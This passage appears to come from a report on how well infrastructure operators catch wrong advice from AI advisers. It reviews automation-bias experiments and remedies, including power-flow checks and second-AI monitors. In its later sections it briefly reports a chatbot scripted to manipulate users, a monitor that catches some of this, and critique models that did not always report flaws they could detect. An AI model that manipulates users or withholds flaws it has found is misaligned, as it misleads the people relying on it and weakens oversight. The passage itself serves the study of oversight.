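The formulas also rest on judgement. Swain and Guttmann tried other spacings between the levels and dropped them because the resulting probabilities looked too low or too high to believe. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the values had no documented technical basis and that engineers have used them unchanged since. They estimated dependence for eight pairs of actions from student operators' errors on a simplified nuclear simulator. The estimates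 ranged from about 20% to 100% of the distance to certain failure. They are rough, since each pair had at most 16 trials and only one or two in which both actions failed, and they concern successive steps in a procedure rather than one party checking another. Still, all of them are above the handbook's "moderate" level. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has developed a newer model based on how a first failure changes the circumstances of the next action. That seems a better fit for an operator who has just read a confident but wrong recommendation.

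### What four minutes do to the miss rate

Vetting catches fewer errors when operators lack time to finish the check. Suppose a full check of the busbar recommendation catches 80% of wrong advice, and operators accept the advice whenever they cannot finish the check. They would miss 40% of wrong advice if they finished the check three times out of four, and 60% if they finished it half the time. For an adviser that is wrong 5% of the time, with the other rates unchanged, this difference raises the combined error rate from 2.4% to 3.3%, above the 3% rate for unaided operators.

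Most experiments suggest the same thing. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), 28 participants assessed pathology images with AI advice, and their score for reliance on that advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 when they were short of time. The score covers both good and bad advice, so the rise could mean a higher miss rate, a lower false rejection rate or both.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, studied people's reliance on wrong advice. Their participants solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. In an experiment with 316 people, those under time pressure followed wrong advice more often when they saw the recommendation before giving their own answer than under the other arrangements. This difference did not appear without time pressure. An earlier experiment with 159 people gave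 mixed results, partly because participants who had worked under time pressure kept behaving the same way after it was removed. Swaroop and colleagues also cite work in which time pressure sometimes lowered reliance, depending on the task and on when the pressure began. Logic puzzles are very different from control-room work, but whether operators see the advice before or after forming their own judgement probably matters there too.

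Time pressure also makes unaided operators worse, and this can outweigh its effect on vetting. Suppose it doubles *h* to 6% and raises the miss rate to 60%. The combined error rate is then 3.7%, which is worse than in calm conditions but well below the 6% for hurried operators working alone. A regulator who compared hurried operators using the adviser with calm operators working alone, whose error rate is 3%, would wrongly conclude that the adviser increases errors.

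The assumption about rejected advice is weakest here. An operator who spends three of the four minutes finding a flaw in the recommendation has one minute left to work out an alternative. Strigini and colleagues warn more generally that a person who has received wrong advice may perform differently than they would have with no advice. With the adviser that is wrong 2% of the time, operators reject about 11% of all recommendations. If they then erred in more than about 19% of those cases, instead of the assumed 3%, the adviser would offer no advantage.

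### Why a low miss rate does not settle the question

A control room can be safer with an adviser even if its operators vet badly. If the adviser is wrong 2% of the time, and operators accept all its mistakes and reject 10% of its good advice, the combined error rate is 2.3%, still below the unaided 3%. When the adviser is extremely accurate, vetting can do more harm than good. At an adviser error rate of 0.5%, operators who accepted everything would err 0.5% of the time. Operators who missed half the mistakes and rejected 10% of the good advice would err slightly more often, because rejecting good advice would add more errors than catching bad advice removed. This holds only if all errors count equally. If accepted mistakes counted as five times worse than other errors, checking would again be worthwhile.

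A low miss rate also doesn't guarantee safety. Suspicious operators might miss only 5% of wrong recommendations but reject 90% of correct ones. If the adviser is wrong 10% of the time, their combined error rate is 3.2%, which is worse than having no adviser. A low miss rate can also be inadequate when some errors are more severe than others. With the same adviser, a miss rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 10% give a total error rate of 5.5% when errors are weighted five to one for severity.

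In practice, much of the benefit may come from accepting good advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people the AI's top two answers to questions it had low confidence in. People's accuracy on these questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%, mainly because they adopted correct suggestions rather than overriding wrong ones. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the full set of questions, which limits what even perfect vetting could add.

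An adviser with a higher error rate can be the better one to install if operators catch more of its mistakes. An adviser that is wrong 4% of the time, with mistakes so plausible that operators miss 70% of them, gives a combined error rate of 3.1%. One that is wrong 5% of the time, but whose mistakes operators miss only 30% of the time, gives 1.9%. Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise the expected result of person and model together, and often got a better expected result from a less accurate model. The gains were less consistent when they scored the decisions actually made, and on some datasets the result got worse. Their method also relies on people using the model's stated confidence to decide when to check its advice. Xu and colleagues found that their model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so an operator could not have used its confidence that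 way.

A utility can't replace these measurements with the rate at which operators accept the advice, even though software can log that rate automatically. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that the same acceptance rate can produce very different results. If an adviser is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, they could be right in every case, by rejecting only the wrong recommendations, or in only a third of cases, by accepting all of the wrong ones and half of the right ones.

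## How often do people catch wrong advice?

No published experiment seems to have measured how often people who run a power grid, water system or nuclear plant fail to catch wrong advice from an AI. The available figures come from pilots, doctors, military cadets, students and online volunteers, who followed wrong advice about 8% to 80% of the time. Much of that spread comes from differences in experimental design, so an average would mean little.

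### Pilots and a bad route through the storms

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes the experiment most like the overloaded-line case. Thirty airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, used a computer tool to reroute an aircraft around bad weather. Ten could only sketch routes, for which the computer calculated fuel use and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met their limits on turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the computer proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem, much as an AI adviser would.

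In one case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer proposed a poor route. It treated the weather forecast as certain and sent the aircraft between two severe thunderstorms that could grow together. Four of the ten pilots who were automatically shown this route chose it, as did three of the ten who could request routes and one of the ten who sketched their own. With groups this small, the difference between four and one could easily be chance. The pilot who sketched the route made the same mistake without any advice, so the computer may not have caused all four errors in the automatic group.

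The pilots who went wrong had considered alternatives first. Nine of the ten who received automatic proposals worked through more than one kind of detour in detail, compared with five of the ten sketchers. Several of them drew a western route, noticed moderate turbulence near its end, rejected it for that one fault and fell back on the computer's route without considering how uncertain the forecast was. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route. A log of his session would have looked like careful vetting. An operator could likewise test one alternative to the busbar recommendation, find a small problem with it and return to the adviser's choice.

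In another case, the same tool helped. Headwinds made a southern detour slower, but four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes took it, using about 3% more fuel and flying eight minutes longer. All ten pilots who received automatic proposals went north.

### Prompts that contradicted the gauges

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick's 1999 experiment on automation bias put 80 student volunteers, none of them pilots, in a simulated cockpit (Aviation Today, 2000). *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail.

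The students flew eight short simulated flights with 100 events that called for a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that gave instructions on when and how to respond. The aid gave no instruction for six events and a wrong one for six others. Skitka had told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. On average, they underrated the aid, estimating that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for the people who oversee a system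 to be aware that it can err, but that awareness did not make these students check the aid.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. They gained more on the 88 events where the aid was right than they lost on the 12 where it failed. The combined error formula predicts this pattern when an adviser is right often enough.

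Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of research on complacency and automation bias found both in experts as well as novices, particularly when several tasks competed for their attention. An operator working through a storm is more likely to be in that situation than a student watching one screen.

### Doctors who received altered diagnoses

Two recent randomised trials tested doctors by altering a language model's answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the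 six recommendations.

The doctors who received altered advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

These figures don't measure how often doctors missed wrong advice. The scores are averages over all six cases, three of which had sound advice in both groups. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the gap in first-choice diagnoses would be about 29 percentage points on the altered cases. Consulting the model was also optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on doctors who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

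The comparison group received correct advice, but testing the restriction would require a group that received none. Part of the gap therefore comes from correct advice helping the other doctors, and the trial cannot show whether wrong advice left doctors worse off than working alone. Older research on clinical software made that comparison. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites a pooled estimate that wrong computer advice makes an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely in relative terms. A doctor who would be wrong in 20% of cases unaided would therefore be wrong in about 25% with bad advice.

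Doctors still missed errors when they used a newer model. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors, who also had AI training, worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1. The model's advice on three of the cases again contained deliberate errors. Doctors who saw a warning cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not, so the doctors without it had been leaving avoidable mistakes in place.

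In both trials people wrote the errors, but an AI adviser in a control room would make its own. Those mistakes may be harder to spot, because models tend to make them where the evidence really is misleading, or easier, if the model contradicts itself in its explanation.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Their 1,372 participants solved puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Most could consult a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had set up to randomly give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, with a short rationale.

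In the first study, held in a university laboratory, participants consulted the assistant on slightly more than half of the puzzles. They followed its answer 79.8% of the time when it was wrong and 92.7% of the time when it was right, so they could tell wrong answers from right ones, but not well. Participants with the assistant were also about 12 percentage points more confident in their answers than those without it, although half of its answers were wrong.

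The puzzles themselves explain a good part of the 80% miss rate. People without the assistant solved only 45.8% of them, and those who got a puzzle wrong had often fallen for the same answer that the faulty assistant gave. The assistant's wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 points, to 31.5%. The experiment is close to a worst case for vetting, because the adviser fails where its user is likely to fail too. This could happen in a control room if a faulty meter misled both the adviser and the operator.

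Shaw and Nave also tested whether people surrender because nothing is at stake. In their third study, some participants earned money for each right answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been correct. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of the right ones. They still failed to reject about 58% of the wrong answers. Operators have far more at stake than a 20-cent bonus, but they seldom get such quick and clear feedback, and they may never learn that a switching action was only the second-best choice.

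Participants followed wrong answers about as often with a 30-second limit (72.3%) as without one (74.6%). They followed right answers less often with the limit (67.4% against 80.3%), but the difference between these two effects was not statistically significant. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three studies, however, time pressure increased surrender.

The combined error formula assumes that people who reject advice then do as well as they would have done alone. The pooled data give this only rough support. Under time pressure, about two-thirds of those who rejected a wrong answer still failed the puzzle, almost the same proportion as among hurried people with no assistance. But people who reject wrong answers tend to be better reasoners, so they should have failed less often than people with no assistance. Perhaps reading the wrong answer took away that advantage.

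### Cadets who answered first

Cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had the lowest miss rate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries. Participants had up to ten seconds to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

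On the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases and young members of the public in 18.2%. These estimates adjust for age, sex, skill at the task and background in AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that it was still in testing. The young members of the public changed theirs about equally often in either case.

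Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may account for the cadets' advantage, but they cannot prove it, because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after three years in which AI tools had become familiar. The survey's design matters at least as much. Everyone committed to an answer before seeing the advice, so people counted as following bad advice only if they abandoned a judgement they had just made. Those whose first answer was already wrong did not count, even if the AI confirmed it. An operator who opens a screen with the busbar recommendation already on it has not committed to an answer first.

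### Studies of infrastructure operators

There is very little direct evidence from control rooms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, describes GridOptions as the first AI decision-support tool to enter the control room of a transmission company. It gives operators evidence for and against several options, rather than a single option to accept or reject. Its designers hope this will limit both excessive and insufficient reliance on the tool. The relevant measure of whether it does would be the share of poor options that operators reject.

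*Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes simulator training for operators from four utilities at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. The trainer stopped at intervals to ask what had changed on the grid, what state it was in and what would happen next, then rated the answers from 1 to 5. The ratings measure how well operators understand the situation, which they need to do to vet advice. They don't measure how often operators catch wrong advice, because the training included no adviser. The laboratory's next course will record which displays an operator opens after an event such as the loss of a generator, and compare the sequence with an ideal one. Such records could also show whether an operator looked at the outage log before accepting a recommendation.

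The best evidence on professionals in a comparable job comes from air traffic control. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) had controllers look for aircraft on conflicting courses with and without an automated aid. The controllers did better with the aid when it was reliable, but when it failed to flag a conflict, they were less likely to notice that conflict than when they worked manually. Skitka's student participants showed the same pattern, but the controllers were trained and doing something close to their own work. Because the study tested missed warnings, it provides little evidence about how often controllers would accept a wrong instruction.

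For nuclear and water operators who receive wrong advice from a modern AI system, there seems to be no published figure at all.

### Turning down good advice

Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested how often air traffic controllers reject good advice. They recorded how each controller resolved conflicts between aircraft in a simulator. Later they replayed the same traffic, disguised so that the controller would not recognise it, and presented either the controller's own earlier solution or a colleague's as a machine's advice. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', but they still rejected about a quarter of their own.

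One explanation is that controllers distrust machines. Another is that a traffic conflict often has several acceptable solutions, and a controller may prefer a different one on a different day. In that case, a rejection does little harm if the controller has time to carry out the alternative. Either way, the 10% false rejection rate assumed in the previous section's examples may be too low for some control rooms. At 25%, the adviser that is wrong 2% of the time would reduce the combined error rate from 3% to about 1.8%, compared with 1.3% at the 10% rate.

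Kahn and colleagues report a much higher figure, but it may overstate how often people reject correct advice. They found "algorithm aversion" in about 45% of trials among both cadets and the public, and concluded that people reject correct advice more often than they accept wrong advice. They counted a trial as aversion whenever the AI was right and the participant did not switch answers. Judging by the total number of trials, this appears to include participants whose first answer was already correct and who had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

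They also give an example of the harm that rejecting correct advice can do. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

Doctors can also leave good advice unused. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access gained little from a model that was mostly right, so failing to catch its errors was hardly the issue.

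### People and AI together against either alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision, as an operator does. Adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better alone, but the combination tended to outperform both when people were better alone.

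Those experiments predate today's models, but later results look similar. In Shaw and Nave's first study, participants with an assistant that was right half the time solved about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than the assistant itself, while people working alone solved 46%. The advantage over working alone disappeared when participants received payment and feedback. They solved 63% of puzzles with the assistant available and 64% without it.

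The finding about people alone matters most for the proposed restriction, because a control room without an AI adviser has only its operators and their conventional tools. The other finding, that people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone, bears on whether AI should control infrastructure directly. Supporters of automation could cite it once AI outperforms operators, but the pooled studies hardly tested decisions in which a single mistake can black out a city.

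### Why rare errors are easier to miss

In the doctors' trials, the cadets' task and the puzzle studies, about half of the advice was wrong. No utility would buy an adviser that was wrong that often. If an adviser is wrong 2% of the time, an operator who works 180 shifts a year and receives one consequential recommendation per shift will get three or four wrong ones a year.

People are more likely to miss things that are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a rough stand-in for screening luggage at an airport. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar effect among radiologists. When the researchers slipped test mammograms into the normal hospital workload, where cancer is rare, the radiologists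 missed about 30% of the cancers. They missed about 12% when half of the images showed cancer.

Searchers who rarely find a target give up sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. Some of their misses are due to haste. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the increase in misses when targets are rare largely vanished if volunteers could correct their last response, but an operator who has just connected two busbars may not be able to undo the action.

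The more reliable an adviser is, the stronger the evidence an operator needs before rejecting its advice. Suppose a recommendation strikes the operator as odd in 90% of the cases where it is wrong and 10% of the cases where it is right. If the adviser is wrong half the time, 90% of odd-looking recommendations are wrong, and nobody would accept one. If the adviser is wrong 2% of the time, only about 16% of them are wrong, even though the operator is just as good at telling wrong recommendations from right ones.

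An operator who accepts any advice that is more likely right than wrong would then accept every recommendation. That would be a mistake if the operator's own judgement is wrong only 3% of the time, since an error rate of 16% is much worse. But the operator will learn from experience to accept the advice, because most rejections will look like wasted effort. This is consistent with research on automation. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

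This does not make a more accurate adviser more dangerous overall. By Wolfe and colleagues' figures, lowering the share of pictures with a tool from 10% to 1% nearly doubles the miss rate, but the number of missed tools per 1,000 pictures still falls from 16 to 3. If vetting behaves like visual search, though, a trial in which half of the advice is wrong could be misleading, because operators might miss 7% of the wrong advice in the trial but 30% in service, where wrong advice is rarer.

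Vetting advice differs somewhat from visual search because a load-flow calculation finds a reversed current just as well on the thousandth run as on the first. The rarity of wrong advice can only affect whether the operator runs the calculation and what they do with a surprising result.

### How far the results carry over to control rooms

The table sets out the main miss rates along with two features that affect them.

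| Experiment | Participants | Share of advice that was wrong | Wrong advice followed | Answered before seeing the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layton and colleagues, automatic proposals | 10 airline pilots | One case designed to mislead | 40% | No |
| Skitka | 40 students with the aid | About 6% of instructions | 65% | No |
| Shaw and Nave, first study | 238 volunteers with the assistant | About half | 80% of the wrong answers consulted | Not required |
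| Shaw and Nave, with payment and feedback | 238 volunteers | About half | 58% of the wrong answers consulted | Not required |
| Kahn and colleagues, public | 702 young adults | About half | 18% | Yes |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | 236 cadets | About half | 8% | Yes |

Operators would probably do better than most of these groups. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the studies reporting automation bias had used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. Three studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker bias, and all four studies that found no bias had also used experts on their own work. Seven studies is a small sample, and their tasks may not resemble grid switching, but the pattern makes sense. An operator knows roughly what the current on a line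 should do when a busbar closes, and can compare the advice with that. However, the students in Skitka's cockpit study did not check their gauges, even though they knew the gauges were completely reliable.

A sense of responsibility may help too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that those who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. They found this link only in a later analysis of their data. Telling pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect, so the attitude seems to matter more than the instruction. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, so regulators should be wary of relying on operators' own accounts of what they checked.

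Other features of the job suggest a higher miss rate. Wrong advice will be rarer than in almost all of these experiments, and alarms will compete for attention. Rejecting advice is also more work than accepting it. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra effort. In most of the other experiments, rejecting advice took almost no effort.

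The cadets' 8% miss rate is probably too low for an operator who sees the recommendation first and has four minutes, and Shaw and Nave's 80% is too high for someone who knows the equipment. Layton and colleagues' study had the most relevant mix of expertise and realism, but it tested only ten pilots, with one bad recommendation each. A utility planning without its own trial could defend assuming a miss rate of around 50% more easily than one of 10%. The true rate could differ widely between control rooms with the same adviser.

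## Can vetting be made more reliable?

Some remedies lower the miss rate, but usually by a modest amount, and several also make people reject more good advice. The combined error formula gives the point at which a remedy reduces errors overall. If unaided operators err on 3% of decisions and the adviser is wrong 5% of the time, a remedy must cut the miss rate by more than 0.6 percentage points for each point it adds to the false rejection rate. If the adviser is wrong only 2% of the time, the cut must exceed 1.5 points, because there are fewer errors to catch and more good advice that could be rejected.

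### Explanations and confidence displays

When an AI adviser explains its advice, operators should be able to compare its reasons with what they know about the grid, but people often treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) asked 199 online volunteers to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a photograph of a meal and choose a replacement. Some of them received advice with an explanation from a simulated AI that was right on three-quarters of the questions. When the AI named the wrong ingredient, these participants followed it 64% of the time and found the right one only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people who answered the same questions without AI. Showing some participants a confidence figure as well whenever the AI was unsure made no significant difference.

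Explanations seem to help when they make advice easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. In their maze experiments, explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer quick to verify. Lists of sources may work the same way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when the model listed its sources.

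People also rely less on a language model that expresses doubt in the first person, according to *Is That Clear?* (2026). This only helps if the model expresses doubt in the right places, which Xu and colleagues' model did not.

A paragraph of reasoning would therefore add little to the busbar recommendation. Links to the outage log and the meter at the far end of the line would add a few seconds and save the operator a search, but the operator would still have to open them.

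### Deciding before the advice appears

Operators who choose an action before seeing the AI's recommendation have something to compare it with. Buçinca and colleagues tested this approach in a task that involved choosing ingredients, along with two other ways of holding advice back: a 30-second wait and a button that people had to press to see the advice. Participants followed wrong advice 48% of the time with these designs, compared with 64% without them, and the three designs did not differ significantly. When the advice was wrong, participants chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, up from 8% but well below the 49% that people managed with no AI.

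Across all questions, however, the designs made almost no difference. Participants got 57% right when the AI held its advice back and 56% when it didn't. These averages imply that they lost about five points on questions where the AI was right.

A similar trade-off in a control room might lower the miss rate from 50% to 38% and raise the false rejection rate from 10% to 15%. If the adviser is wrong 5% of the time, the combined error rate falls from 2.9% to 2.4%. If it is wrong 2% of the time, the combined rate falls only from 1.3% to 1.2%.

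Utilities can't choose a design by asking operators which one they like. In the meal experiment, participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. The benefit may also vary between people. On the stricter measure, which required both the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement, only people who enjoy demanding mental work gained significantly.

The main drawback of deciding first is the time it takes. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues define the "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If busbar switching takes a minute, an operator with four minutes has to decide within three, and working out a remedy by hand could use all three. Operators could recover some of that time by forming a view while the adviser is still calculating. Deciding first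 also fails when a faulty reading misleads both the operator and the adviser, because their agreement then makes the operator more confident in a wrong action.

### Prompts that force reflection

Another approach is to show people the advice and make them answer a question about it before they accept it. Later tests of such prompts have been disappointing. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no prompt.

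People who examined assumptions accepted faulty plans least often, and those who answered what-if questions accepted them most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people given no prompt. Participants still rated the what-if questions as more helpful.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a test in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them. Participants who received no intervention complied with 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Warnings from a separate AI monitor cut this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a reply to the warning, their compliance was not detectably lower than with no intervention. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The paper also cites work by Vejandla and colleagues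 on mental health emergencies, in which forced reflection failed to protect people from biased AI advice.

Prompting the operator to check another source may work better than prompting more thought. The operator can answer "Are you sure?" from the adviser's screen, but has to look elsewhere to answer "What does the far-end meter read?" None of these experiments compared the two kinds of prompt directly, and an operator with four minutes to act has time for one or two such questions at most.

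### Training with seeded errors

Letting operators experience an adviser's errors works better than telling them it can be wrong. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people on a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw some wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the relevant readings before accepting the aid's advice. They still didn't check everything, and more checking doesn't by itself mean that people accept fewer errors.

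*Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), a follow-up to Skitka's cockpit experiment, found that training focused on automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions but no more likely to notice events that the automated aid failed to report. The same training might therefore help operators reject a bad switching recommendation but do little to help them notice what an alarm summary leaves out.

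Training operators with seeded errors takes simulator time and probably leads them to reject somewhat more good advice. The seeded errors should resemble the adviser's own mistakes. If trainers always reverse the effect of a switch, operators will learn to look for reversed effects and may overlook an outdated breaker position. A new version of the adviser could make the training obsolete.

Planting errors in the AI's advice during live work would keep operators in practice at catching them, but an operator who accepts a planted recommendation might move real equipment unless the software intercepts the command. Planted errors would also take up time that operators need during an emergency.

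### A second person

If two operators each miss 50% of wrong recommendations and judge independently, 25% would get past both. In practice, they share a room and a screen, and they usually agree. Nuclear engineers sometimes assume "high" dependence between checkers, which would raise the figure to about 38%.

Adding a second reviewer may not make vetting more reliable. *Automation Bias and Errors* compared two-person crews sharing a display with people working alone, and found the crews just as likely to follow wrong instructions from an automated aid and to miss events that it did not report.

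Dividing the work is more promising. While one operator runs a simulation, the other can call the substation and read the far-end meter, ideally before seeing the recommendation. The two checks are then less alike, and the operators can complete more checks in four minutes. But filling one extra post around the clock takes about five full-time employees, which a large grid company can afford more easily than a small water utility.

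### What a power-flow simulation catches

The remedies discussed so far all depend on improving somebody's judgement. Operators could also test an AI's advice in a power-flow simulation, which gives the same result whether or not they are tired or impressed by the adviser. They already test their own solutions this way, so the check would be familiar.

Suppose a substation feeds the city from two separate busbars. Busbar 1 supplies 1,000 megawatts, which flowed over two parallel lines until the storm knocked out one of them. All of it now flows over the other, which has a limit of 850 megawatts. Busbar 2 supplies 200 megawatts over the third line. The adviser recommends joining the busbars so that the combined 1,200 megawatts can flow over both remaining lines.

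Power divides between parallel lines in inverse proportion to their reactance, the opposition that a line offers to changes in alternating current. If the third line has twice the reactance of the surviving line, it takes a third of the power. The simulation therefore predicts 400 megawatts on the third line and 800 on the surviving line, which brings the latter back within its limit. (This leaves out losses and voltage, which a full simulation would include.)

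The simulation gives these same two figures in every row of the table below, but the advice is sound in only one.

| Situation | Actual flow after switching: surviving line / third line | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Model and readings are correct; the third line can carry 600 MW | 800 / 400 MW | The overload ends |
| As above, but the third line can carry only 350 MW | 800 / 400 MW | New overload on the third line, which the simulation reveals in advance |
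| One of the third line's two circuits is out for maintenance, but the model shows both in service | 960 / 240 MW | The surviving line is still 13% over its limit; the simulation misses this |
| The third line's meter is stuck at 200 MW while the line carries 560 MW | 1,040 / 520 MW | The overload gets worse; the simulation misses this |

The simulation detects the new overload because it compares the predicted flow on every line with that line's limit, including lines the adviser was not trying to relieve. It would also detect a simple mistake about the direction of the effect, like the one at Landesbergen, as long as its inputs were right.

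It can't detect the maintenance outage or the stuck meter, because both have corrupted its inputs. A call to the substation would reveal the outage. Other meters would expose the false reading, since the city would be receiving 1,560 megawatts rather than 1,200. Grid companies already run software called a state estimator that looks for such mismatches, but it needs enough meters to compare. If one meter is the only source of data on a flow, a plausible false value can go unnoticed.

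The operator also has to check what would happen after one more failure. If the third line tripped after the switching, the surviving line would have to carry all 1,200 megawatts, 41% over its limit. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) includes this step in a proposed procedure for TenneT, the Dutch and German grid company that uses the GridOptions tool. After an unplanned outage, the operator would ask for a study of further failures, limited to one region and to less than five minutes, though even that could be too slow for the overloaded line.

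A utility could save time by automatically simulating every recommendation and withholding any that fail. Suppose the adviser is wrong 5% of the time and the simulation stops 80% of those errors without stopping any good advice. Out of every 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong and 10 of those reach the operator. These errors are harder to spot, so suppose operators miss 90% of them. The combined error rate, which includes mistakes in the decisions that operators then make alone, falls from 2.9% to about 1.3%. A regulator who looked only at the operators' miss rate would see it rise from 50% to 90% and might conclude that vetting had become worse.

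### When a second AI helps

A second AI can search for faults that neither the operator nor the simulation would find. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people found about 50% more flaws in short summaries when they were given a language model's criticisms. Even a model that shares the adviser's design can help, since recognising a flaw is often easier than avoiding it. But the models in that study did not always describe flaws they could detect, so a lack of criticism is weak evidence that the advice is sound.

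In *AI Watchdog*, a monitor's warnings made people comply less with manipulative recommendations, but people did not flag more of them or report greater awareness of manipulation. They may have shifted some of their trust to the monitor. That helps when the monitor is right, but its classifications agreed with the script about 80% of the time in use, down from 92% when the researchers selected it. An operator who defers to such a monitor will reject some good advice and accept some bad advice with extra confidence.

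A second AI used to check the first will mostly repeat its mistakes if both rely on the same stuck meter or outdated network model. Buying the second AI from another vendor doesn't solve this, and different language models tend to make some of the same errors even when they don't share faulty data.

A tool that checks the adviser's recommendation is more useful if it is given the outage log, the far-end readings and reports from field crews, but not the adviser's explanation. Because a bare verdict that the recommendation is unsafe would itself need vetting, the tool should also report a discrepancy that the operator can confirm in seconds, such as "the third line's meter shows 200 megawatts, but the city's intake implies 560".

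### Bainbridge's ironies

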